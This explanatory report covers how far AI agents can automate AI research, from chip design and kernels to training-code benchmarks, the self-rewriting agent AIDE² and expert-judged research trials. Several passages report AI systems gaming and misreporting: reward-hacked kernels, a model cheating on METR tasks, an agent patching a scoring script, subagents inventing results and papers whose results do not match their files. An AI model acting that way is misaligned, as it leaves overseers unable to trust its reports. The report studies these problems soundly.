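# What AI systems would need to improve AI chips and training software without people

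## The work to be automated and its requirements

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Part of this work produces the chips that AI models run on, and part produces the software that trains the models. For most of the field's history, people did all of it with ordinary tools. AI systems now do a growing share, mostly as agents, which are language models that work through many steps using tools such as a code editor, a terminal and simulators.

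In the mid-1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that the first machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. AI companies now have plans in this direction. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. The report, from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes better hardware in AI R&D, alongside data, algorithms and training procedures.

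### From architecture to silicon

An accelerator is a chip built to run or train AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common. An accelerator does an enormous number of multiplications at once, and designers spend much of their effort keeping its arithmetic units supplied with data.

The work begins with architecture. Designers decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them, how data will move between the two and how precisely the chip will represent numbers. They have to guess which models people will be running when the chip arrives. Engineers then write the design at what they call the register-transfer level (RTL). For every cycle of the chip's clock, RTL code specifies which values the circuit works out and which it keeps for later. RTL looks much like a computer program, and researchers were testing language models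 on it by 2023.

Verification comes next, and often takes more labour than writing the RTL. Engineers run the design in a simulator on test inputs and compare the outputs with the specification. For some properties they use formal verification, a mathematical proof that covers every possible input. Synthesis software then translates the RTL into a network of logic gates, and placement-and-routing software gives each gate a position on the silicon and draws the wires between them. Engineers cannot estimate the chip's speed well until this point, because much of the delay is in the wires. If a signal arrives too late, they go back and change the RTL.

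Engineers judge a correct design by its power, performance and area, or PPA. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, give one way to write the trade-off. The designer tries to make this sum as small as possible:

αP + β/f + γA

Here P is the power the design draws, f is its highest clock frequency and A is its area. The Greek letters are weights that also put the three quantities on a common scale. Correctness is a separate requirement that the design must meet before the sum means anything, and it is hard to establish. Shen and colleagues point out that neither successful compilation nor successful simulation shows that a design does what its specification intended or is ready to fabricate.

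Tape-out is the handover of the finished design to the manufacturer. The factory, or foundry, makes a set of masks from the design, prints the circuit onto silicon wafers layer by layer, and then cuts, packages and tests the chips. Software can sometimes work around a mistake found after tape-out. Otherwise the company pays for new masks and waits for another batch.

### The software that trains a model

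The lowest level of the training software consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one heavy computation on an accelerator, such as multiplying two large matrices. Training runs the same few kernels so often that a modest speed-up in one saves a good deal of money. Training also requires text, code and image data, which developers collect, filter and increasingly generate with other models.

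In pretraining, a model practises predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection, and its average error is called the pretraining loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this loss as a measure of how well the raw model can compress the information in text. Post-training turns the raw model into a useful one, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Agents would therefore need to improve post-training as well as pretraining.

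Developers use evaluation to measure whether a new model is better than the last one, and at which tasks. All of this work depends on infrastructure, the systems that split a model across thousands of accelerators, schedule jobs and recover when a machine fails during a run.

The two chains of work meet at the kernel, since every new accelerator needs kernels written for it. Shen and colleagues surveyed the use of language models in seven stages of this work, from accelerator design to data supply and power management. They found that most methods cover only one stage. Nobody had yet examined the link from accelerator design to kernel development.

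### Why the hardware loop is slower

If an agent has an idea for multiplying matrices with less traffic between memory and the arithmetic units, it can implement the idea in software as a new kernel. It writes the kernel, compares its outputs with those of the old one and times it, and a few minutes later it can try a variation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a similar test in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). A model must speed up code that trains a small AI model, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make that code four times as fast. Other software ideas take longer to judge. The benefit of a new training method may appear only in a large run, which can last weeks.

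Implementing the same idea in hardware requires a new circuit. The agent might write the RTL in an afternoon, and within hours or days, simulators and synthesis software would estimate how well the circuit works. But to measure the physical circuit, somebody has to finish the rest of the chip, verify it, tape it out and wait months for the foundry to make it. A whole chip project commonly takes years. Engineers then have to install the chips in data centres and write new kernels for them before any model trains faster. Faster design shortens only part of this process, so AI systems could improve their own training software many times before an improved chip reached them.

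### Three stages of automation

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do the work people now do to build AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes degrees of automation, from AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every step.

Automation of this work falls into three stages. In the first, a person decides what to do, does much of it, and uses a model to draft code or find bugs. In the second, AI does most of the work while people choose the goals, judge the results and step in when something goes wrong. In the third, AI does the work without people. They might still watch, and Anthropic expects that they would put most of their effort into oversight and verification, but the work would continue if they stopped.

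As of November 2026, AI agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments, according to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic outlines three possible futures, and in June it thought the most likely was one in which AI development becomes substantially automated and people keep those two jobs.

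If people still do the steering, Amdahl's law can be used to work out how much that matters. Under this rule from computing, the part of a process that has not sped up limits the speed of the whole. If steering took a tenth of the original time and gets no faster, the whole process can go at most ten times faster, however quick the agents are. Anthropic has already had a mild form of this problem: as its agents wrote more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck.

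Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building the next. Definitions vary in strictness. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, said that it is already happening "in the broadest sense". AISI uses the term only for full automation, with no human intervention. However, a process can be automated without being recursive. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, stresses that repeated optimisation alone does not establish recursive improvement, because a gain has to strengthen the system's capacity to produce further gains. If an agent spends a month tuning one kernel without human involvement, the process is recursive only if the tuning leads to a better agent. A process can also be recursive while involving people, as when a company's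 staff use each model to build a stronger one.

### Seven requirements

AISI, the CSET workshop and Anthropic each describe some of what AI systems would need to work without people. This report combines their points in the list below and separates chip design from other engineering.

1. Carrying out engineering and experiments. Toner and colleagues describe this as the work of research engineers: writing the code for an experiment, watching that it does not crash, fixing bugs, finding efficiency gains, collecting data. Somebody else has usually decided what the experiment is for.

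2. Research judgement, which means choosing questions and experiments, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to abandon an approach. Toner and colleagues arrange AI R&D as a ladder with four rungs (engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership), and most of this judgement belongs to the upper two. Anthropic considers the objection that such judgement is what matters most. Its answer is that ideas as important as the Transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, arrive years apart, and that in between most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is a fair point about brilliance. It does not remove the need to choose, since Anthropic also says that its staff, working with its models, now produce far more ideas than the company has the capacity to pursue.

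3. Checking results without a person. A verifier is an automatic check that scores a result. Agents can work against a good verifier day and night, but a weak one invites reward hacking, which is raising a score by exploiting a flaw in how it is measured instead of doing the intended task. A kernel that merely returns stored answers to the test inputs will look extremely fast. Shen and colleagues make the general point that the feedback an agent receives is a stand-in for what engineers want, so a design can score well and still fail in use. Wen counts the quality of feedback and independent validation among the central constraints on recursive self-improvement. For many research results no verifier exists at all: it is hard to write a program that can tell whether a surprising finding is real.

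4. Designing chips that are both correct and better. The CSET ladder puts chip design on its lowest rung, together with coding and debugging. Tape-out is the reason to treat it separately. A programmer can repair a bad kernel the same afternoon, while a chip designer has to be right beforehand, on the strength of simulation and proof, and has to improve on good existing chips as well.

5. Dividing and combining work among many agents. As Chan and colleagues note, a company could run numerous copies of an automated researcher around the clock, as long as it had the compute (processing capacity) for them. The copies amount to a research group only if something hands out the tasks, passes findings along and joins the pieces. Part of that job falls to the harness, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and sometimes fellow agents. If one agent designs a chip's memory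 controller and another its arithmetic units, both parts can pass their own tests and still fail to work together.

6. Running for weeks without human correction. Toner and colleagues think that high degrees of automation will probably require AI systems to complete, reliably, tasks that take people several months. They add two abilities that today's tests measure poorly. One is coping with "messy" tasks, in which the goal is vague and success is hard to measure, and the other is picking up new facts and skills along the way. Long tasks are hard partly because mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never notices an error, gets through a thousand steps cleanly only about 37% of the time. Real agents do catch many of their errors, so over a period of weeks the mistakes that matter are the ones they miss.

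7. Obtaining compute, manufactured chips and power. This is less a skill than a supply. Agents could meet every other requirement and still have to wait for a foundry or a grid connection. Anthropic names chip fabrication, grid expansion and interconnect bandwidth as possible limits on the pace of progress, and expects compute to be the main limit once AI systems build their own successors. Somebody also has to raise the money and buy or rent the machines. Even agents that designed a chip entirely by themselves would, for now, depend on people in foundries to make it.

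### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence covers all seven requirements. Benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, give repeatable numbers and an early signal, because a capability exists before companies adopt it. However, they mostly measure engineering, on tasks tidier than real ones. Trials in which experts judge open-ended research come closer to measuring research judgement, but they are slow and the judges can disagree. In chip design, a demonstration can show that something is possible at least once, and a controlled test can show how often it works, though usually in simulation rather than on a physical chip. Experiments with groups of agents can show whether a group achieves more than a single agent with the same resources.

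Company records describe real work, including uplift, which is how many times faster people work with AI help than without it. But these records arrive late, and Toner and colleagues warn that companies may release them selectively, for example to attract investment. Measurements of the pace of progress often use effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same loss with half the computation, effective compute doubles on the same chips. These measurements can show that progress has sped up, but not whether AI caused it. Researchers can use economic models to work out what would follow from stated assumptions, and experts can say which assumptions they find plausible, though experts at the CSET workshop disagreed widely. Chan and colleagues recommend reading measures in combination, since each has weaknesses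 that others can offset. Toner and colleagues also caution that much of the data on ideation and strategy may appear only shortly before full automation.

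## Agents improving training code against a fixed score

In many tests of automated AI research, an agent receives code that trains a model and has to improve the result's score within a limit on time or money. A person has already chosen the goal, so the agent needs research judgement only to decide what to try.

### The propose-run-score loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees and now an independent researcher, published autoresearch, a small project that several later studies build on. A coding agent works on 630 lines of Python that train a small language model. It may edit one file, which contains the model's architecture, the training loop and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's weights as it learns). It has to leave alone the file that prepares the data and computes the score. The agent then repeats these steps:

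1. It reads the code and the results so far and proposes a change, such as a higher learning rate or a differently shaped layer.
2. It edits the file and trains the model for five minutes.
3. A fixed script measures the model's error on text outside the training data.
4. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The five-minute limit keeps the comparison fair. A bigger model might learn more from each batch of text, but it gets through fewer batches, so the agent keeps it only if it scores better within the limit. A failed experiment also uses at most five minutes of training. Kahn (2026) reported in *The Karpathy Loop* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, so about 97% of its attempts produced no improvement. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a somewhat larger model, which trained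 11% faster. Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on company data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older methods were useless by comparison, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. Later evidence somewhat favours the critics. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which the agent's edits behaved like a search over hyperparameters, the numerical settings of a training run, and did worse than two standard search algorithms. But a five-minute run of one short script leaves little to discover beyond good settings, so the result may reflect the task more than the agents' abilities.

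The agent in autoresearch was also not improving itself, as Kahn points out. It was tuning a different and much smaller model.

### What agents score

The speed-up test that Anthropic runs at every model release uses the same loop, with speed as the score. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the company's small training program about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times as fast for a skilled person.

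Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it does not describe a real training speed-up. The code that trains a leading model leaves less room, because engineers have already removed much of its inefficiency. The comparison between models is more informative, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with a person is too, but the person had a day at most, and somebody with a month would presumably achieve more than a fourfold speed-up.

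PostTrainBench leaves more of the method to the agent. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, the agent gets a small base model (one that has been through pretraining only), a single Nvidia H100 GPU and ten hours. It has to improve the model without starter code or human help, using any post-training method. The final score is an average over four base models and seven benchmarks. It is compared with the score of the finished versions released by the models' own developers, which is a demanding comparison because the developers' staff were not limited to ten hours on one GPU. Chi and colleagues object that the agent's most powerful choices in this test are which data to collect and which model to start from. If they are right, a high score would show that an agent can run a small post-training project competently, but would be much weaker evidence that it can improve the method of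 training.

OpenAI combines several such tasks in an internal index of recursive self-improvement. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, the tasks include debugging research systems, optimising kernels and training recipes, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher on the index than its predecessor, GPT-5.5. This single aggregate is hard to interpret, because a gain mainly on debugging would mean something quite different from a gain on improving another model. Even with this gain, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) puts none of the three GPT-5.6 models at the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement.

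### AIDE²: eight days of rewriting an agent

In all of these tests, the agent itself stays the same. The company Weco AI instead applied the loop to the agent's own code, in a system called AIDE². *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other.

In the inner loop, a research agent works through a set of tasks much as in autoresearch. It edits code, sees a public score and tries again until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, and then it hands in one solution per task. Some tasks are machine-learning problems, some are optimisation puzzles of the kind found in programming contests, and some ask for a better harness for another agent. The system then scores each solution on private data that the agent never sees. The agent's grade is the average of these private scores:

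g(a) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T) / T

Here a is the agent, T is the number of tasks and each r is the private score on one task.

In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of the versions tried so far and rewrites the best one. The system grades the new version in the same way and keeps it only if its grade beats every earlier one. Every version has the same budget, so a higher grade must come from a better method or from luck. The agent rewrites only the harness and leaves the language models unchanged. Google's Gemini 3 Flash ran the inner loop, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ran the outer one.

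Over eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which were accepted. The best version's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by Weco's own production agent, which people had worked on for two years. Weco ran the whole procedure twice more, and those runs accepted fewer rewrites, two in one and four in the other.

The changes look like sensible engineering. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from a single first draft. The final version maintains solutions in five styles, from conservative to aggressive, and every five steps it takes the best solution so far and continues it in a different style. It also sends the model a short summary instead of the full search history. On two benchmarks this made prompts about fifty times shorter, which can leave money for more attempts. Some of the new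 code was useless. One rule, meant to guard against lucky high scores, did not change any choices when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested three versions of the agent on four benchmarks that the run had not used: contest puzzles, data-science competitions, research codebases and weather forecasting. The final version matched or beat Weco's production agent on all four. The weather result is the most striking because the tasks used to select rewrites included nothing like it, but it comes from one task with three runs per agent. An intermediate version beat the final one on the data-science competitions and weather forecasting, so the last two accepted rewrites did not help everywhere.

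These results don't show that the improved agent was better at making further improvements, because Weco's production agent did all the rewriting throughout the eight days. Srikanth and colleagues checked this separately with what they call an ignition test. They had the best version from the first half of the run do the rewriting for 50 steps, then did the same with the production agent, starting from the same code and running each three times. The average grades ended at 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the production agent. The improved agent got near its final level in about 20 steps instead of 40, which might be a real gain in speed, but with only three runs each it might equally be noise. The team calls the result inconclusive and says further runs would be prohibitively expensive. AIDE² is a good demonstration of automated improvement, but it doesn't show that the improvement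 is recursive in Wen's sense.

### Reward hacking and hidden tests

The loop is prone to reward hacking because it keeps any change that raises the score, and an agent that makes hundreds of attempts has hundreds of chances to come across a flaw in the measurement. A milder problem is that scores are noisy, so if an agent keeps the best of 700 attempts, some of them will have scored well by luck.

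Weco's team measured reward hacking on kernels. Each agent tried to speed up individual operations and saw only how fast its kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into the training loops of three small models and measured how much of the speed-up survived. They counted reward hacking in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 39% for the production agent and 32% for the final agent, although nobody had selected for less hacking. The drop from the original agent to the final one is encouraging, at about nine cases, but the final agent's lead over the production agent is only about three. The definition of reward hacking is also broad, covering speed-ups that simply fail to carry over as well as deliberate tricks.

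Cheating can make a measurement very unreliable. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated on some of the tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half of the time. R&D World reported that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, its usual rule, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

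The usual defence is to have the agent work against one score and then judge its solution on a hidden test, whose score it never sees. This works well against lucky results, because a solution that merely suited the visible data tends to do worse on fresh data. It also removes the reward for memorising answers. It doesn't help with a flaw that both tests share, such as a faulty timer.

Hidden tests also become less reliable when their scores are used repeatedly. In AIDE², the private scores were hidden from the agent under revision, but the outer agent read the resulting grade after every attempt. Over 99 rewrites, the outer agent could have fitted the revised agent to those particular tasks, so the team needed the four further benchmarks. In the same run, one task's private scoring script crashed if any test case failed, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented the crash. The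 patch was harmless, but an agent that can repair the scoring process could also change it to its own advantage, so a person or a further check has to review such patches.

### Memory and search strategy

An agent that works for weeks should get better at the job with experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five agents did so across nine series of related machine-learning tasks. Each series had three to five tasks, usually with 30 minutes per task. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and results from task to task, while the other started afresh each time.

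All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their experience. A quarter of the way through the time limit, the copies with experience led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline the average lead had shrunk to 1.2 points, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gained much (7.6 points). The two strongest agents, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, finished slightly worse with experience than without it. Nearly all the benefit came from a faster or better first attempt. After adjusting for the timing and quality of that attempt, the researchers found that experience didn't improve any agent's performance.

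They also gave some new agents written notes from earlier tasks and, as a control, gave others notes from an unrelated series of tasks. The relevant notes changed how the agents searched but didn't reliably improve their final results, and some agents kept following lessons that no longer applied. The tasks lasted only half an hour, which may be too short for past lessons to matter. Still, research groups depend on accumulated experience, and so far the agents mostly use theirs to get started faster.

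In *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), the most elaborate strategy for choosing the next experiment scored almost the same as a simple one. The paper compared six search strategies, all using the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor. Each strategy ran three times on each of 18 research tasks, with 100 steps per run. The score was the improvement on hidden test data, as a share of the range from the worst possible result to the best. The most elaborate strategy, which explores a branching tree of ideas in four stages and keeps a journal, averaged 0.193. Autoresearch, which only builds on its latest success, averaged 0.192, and the strategy with the strongest theoretical backing scored lowest of the six.

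Zou and colleagues think the explanation lies in the tasks. If many small edits help, an agent can do well by taking each improvement and building on it. If few do, an agent that follows a single line of changes gets stuck, and one that keeps several lines open has a better chance. They built an agent that starts out simply and branches when progress stops, and it beat all six other strategies. They had already seen how those strategies behaved on the same tasks, so the result needs to be repeated on other tasks, but AIDE² arrived at a similar remedy when it learned to continue a good solution in a new style. The two projects are not entirely independent, because Zhengyao Jiang of Weco co-wrote both papers. Neither the number of tokens (pieces of text) an agent read and wrote nor the hours it ran was significantly associated with how well it did.

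### Tuning a method or changing it

Chi and colleagues argue that inventing a better training method matters more for recursive self-improvement than running an existing one well. Hardware limits how fast a kernel can run, whereas a better learning rule makes every later training run more productive, including the run that produces the next agent. They built AI4AI-Bench to see whether agents invent better training methods or run existing ones well.

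The benchmark consists of ten research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. An agent has four hours on one Nvidia B300 GPU to improve the algorithm, and can check its ideas against a quick approximate score as often as it likes. It submits only code, which the researchers run from scratch for up to twelve hours. They then score the resulting model with a test the agent could not run. The original code goes through the same process.

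To compare ten different measures, Chi and colleagues put them on one scale. A useless model scores 0 and the original algorithm scores 0.1. Above that,

score = 0.1 + 0.9 × (share of the distance from the original to the optimum)

One task is to remove weights from a language model with as little damage as possible. Damage is measured by perplexity, which is low when the model predicts text well. With the original code, the resulting model had a perplexity of 53.4, and one agent lowered this to 16.2. That is 30% of the way to a perfect 1 on the logarithmic scale suited to perplexity, and the agent scored 0.37.

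Across 29 combinations of model, harness and reasoning effort, the mean score was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. These scores look worse than they are because the optimum is often unreachable. A perplexity of 1, for example, would require predicting every word of a text with certainty. Comparison with the original code is more informative, and agents scored below it in 124 of 290 attempts, including 19 that produced no usable model.

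Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of the 263 submissions with a change it could classify, 141 changed only the run's length, its settings, which saved version to keep, or how many weights to train. The other 122 changed the learning method, for example through a new objective or update rule, and scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the 141. Stronger models were more likely to attempt such changes, so a weak model would not necessarily gain 0.1 by attempting them. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

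A few of the submissions were impressive. On a task about averaging 72 image models, one agent worked as a good research engineer would. It first built a faster testing rig, which cut the time to evaluate a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds, and then used it to compare five methods. The agents can work this way but do so only some of the time. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests in August.

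### The cost of checking

A language model needs more compute to find out whether a change helped than to propose it. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) measured how compute divides between the two in *The RSI Tax*. They ran agents through long sequences of software tasks and let them revise their notes, skills or harness along the way. The "tax" is the number of tokens an agent spends on improving itself rather than on the tasks.

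In every setting, the three most elaborate methods used more tokens on making and checking revisions than on the tasks themselves. Checking accounted for between 74.8% and 93.6% of these extra tokens, because each proposed revision meant running the agent again on tasks it had already done. In one setting, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its existing skills and 182 million to do the 89 tasks.

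Zhang and colleagues compared these methods with a very simple one, in which the agent looked at its failures after every four tasks and rewrote a short note to itself, with no check on the note. The simple method equalled or beat the accuracy of all three elaborate methods in all four settings, and used about two-thirds fewer tokens. Some of the margins were tiny. In one case it beat the next-best method by a single task out of 89, and the researchers say that the comparison needs repeated runs. The result also comes from software tasks, where a bad note does limited damage, whereas nobody would change a large model's training code because of an unchecked note.

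Checking a change to training code requires a training run, which probably takes more compute than proposing the change. Weco found that grading a rewritten agent cost far more than proposing the rewrite, and chose a cheaper model for the grading runs partly for that reason. In AI4AI-Bench, assessing four hours of an agent's work could take twelve hours of training. If this pattern holds at larger scale, the supply of compute would limit better agents sooner than their coding speed suggests.

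### What a fixed score cannot show

Once an agent passes every test in a suite, its score can't show whether a new version is better. Researchers at Cambridge, NVIDIA and Flower Labs describe this as what normally happens to self-improving agents. Progress slows or stops once an agent has learned everything a fixed evaluator can distinguish, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). In *Who evaluates the evaluator*, Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues (2026) write that the level at which such a system stalls generally depends on how good the system is and how well its makers measure improvement. Improving the evaluator too would require a way to establish that the new evaluator is better, and no fixed score can do that.

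A gain measured in a small experiment also may not hold at full size. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over to a larger model, but that model was still small, and he concedes that the training code of a leading model is far more complex. His plan is for groups of agents to tune small models and promote the best ideas to steadily larger ones, with people contributing "on the edges" if they like. A person or an AI system would have to decide which ideas to try in the expensive runs, and these tests barely cover that decision. People also usually choose the problem, as they did even for the automated researchers that Anthropic assigned to an AI safety question.

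One task in AI4AI-Bench shows how much the choice of score can matter. The original code used reinforcement learning to train a model to solve puzzles that take many moves. The agents that got a perfect score instead generated puzzles in bulk, labelled every step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those answers. That was the right approach if the aim was a model that solves those puzzles. But people study reinforcement learning largely for problems where nobody can supply the best move. A researcher who wanted a better method for those problems would have learned almost nothing from the perfect score, and could not have discovered this from the score alone.

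## Open-ended research judged by experts

Much research has no fixed score to improve. A researcher who asks whether a language model's personality divides into separate traits has to decide which experiments would answer the question and how much evidence is enough. An automatic verifier can't assess those decisions, so a test of research judgement needs another way to grade them.

Researchers have tried several ways to evaluate open-ended research by AI agents. Conference reviewers can grade an agent's paper as they would grade anyone's, and experts who have worked on the same question can grade it more closely. Evaluators can also set a target score and compare how much computing an agent and an expert each need to reach it. Once a project has finished, a judge who knows how it turned out can compare what an agent would have done next with what the researcher did.

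### Papers sent to peer review

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, submitted AI-written papers to conference reviewers. Their system, The AI Scientist, which they described in Nature in March 2026, works in four phases:

1. It builds up a collection of research ideas, searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to existing papers.
2. It writes code and runs experiments. The more autonomous version starts with a rough prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments and then removes components one at a time to see what each contributes. At each stage it tries many variants and continues from the best.
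3. It writes a paper from its notes and plots.
4. An automated reviewer grades the paper.

The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, which averaged above the threshold for acceptance, and the other two fell short of it. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted the highest-scoring paper if the team had not withdrawn it, as planned from the start.

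This was a low bar. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference, and Lu and colleagues judged that none of their three papers was good enough for the main conference. They also picked out the most promising outputs at each stage, so people were choosing what was worth pursuing, which is a large part of research judgement. They rightly point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same papers, but among many others and at greater cost. The models they used, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also well over a year old.

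Peer review is also noisy. In two experiments, NeurIPS, another leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers separately. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes, although Lu's team reported all three of its submissions.

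A reviewer who reads only the manuscript also can't tell whether the experiments support it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents from early 2026 write 117 papers. An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as the 5.42 it gave to a typical human submission to ICLR. All three agents' scores fell when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, and the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference. Reported results did not match the agent's own files in 77% of Kimi Code's papers and 5% of those by OpenAI's Codex.

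### The shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, so it couldn't look up the answer, and asked the paper's authors to grade its work. They call this a shadow evaluation. They wanted judges who knew the question better than a conference reviewer does, and the authors had spent months working on it.

The team ran the test on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. In one, researchers including David Africa of AISI asked whether they could break a language model's persona into traits and control those traits by changing the model's weights. The other, by Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto and colleagues, was about models such as TabPFN, which use some labelled rows to make predictions about a table of data. These models become less accurate, without any warning to the user, when new data differ from the labelled rows.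 The agent had to design an alarm that would sound only when accuracy dropped, using a method that depended on something particular to this kind of model.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. It had GPU credits, its own computer, full web access and $3,000 to spend on model use. It could start subagents and check its remaining time and money at any point. It was told to have its drafts reviewed by a subagent that saw only the finished paper and by three outside AI reviewing tools. The original authors wrote the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and helped set budgets that they thought sufficient.

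People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in the harness, extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours, and asked for a more readable rewrite.

The authors rejected both papers. Africa gave the persona paper 2 out of 6, a "reject", and Nguyen gave the alarm paper 1, a "strong reject". The highest mark on any criterion was 3 out of 4, for the persona paper's originality. Africa found the choice of experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand".

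The engineering went much better. The agents read the literature, repaired broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only obstacle they couldn't overcome was the fault in the harness. Their first ideas were also good, and both authors recognised hypotheses similar to the ones they had started with. The agents began to struggle when those hypotheses failed.

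Kirgis and colleagues sort the failures into five kinds. The first is poor judgement about what a publishable paper requires. The persona agent studied five seemingly hand-picked traits and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each. It had also trained the model on text typical of the trait, so the measure may have been circular. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked well enough, and concluded that no such signal could work well enough. Nguyen called this "proof by example".

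The agents also responded unimaginatively to criticism. The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were honest but dull, even though they had the money to redesign the weak experiments.

The agents also did not start again after an approach failed. The alarm agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper about the negative result.

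Poor use of time and money made this worse. The persona agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Buntz (2026), in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, reports that the two runs used only $1,130 and $1,235.

The agents also lost track of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for that alone.

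The team found no significant reward hacking. The agents dropped attractive initial claims when the evidence contradicted them. Subagents misreported or invented results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

To check whether the harness had caused the problems, the team repeated the TabPFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Most of the problems recurred, including underpowered experiments and no new contribution. The agent had the opposite budget problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days with almost 100 hours left. It did improve on the first run by finding a real dataset with a data shift, whereas Opus 4.8 had relied mostly on artificial shifts.

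Two questions is a very small sample, and both asked for a new idea. Incremental questions might have suited the agents better. The judges knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had their own answers in mind. Africa remarked in a side note that the agent's paper missed the point of his own, which is a fair complaint but a severe standard for an agent that had never seen his paper. Several members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The task required a paper, so an agent with nothing to report could not say so.

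These limits make it hard to say how often agents would fail on other questions, but they do little to excuse the two papers' faults. The reviewers found specific problems, such as an unsupported generalisation and a possibly circular measure, and the agent's own AI reviewer found many of the same ones. The outcome was not a great surprise, since twelve of the study's collaborators had given a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance before the experiment. Nearly all of them wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't fix.

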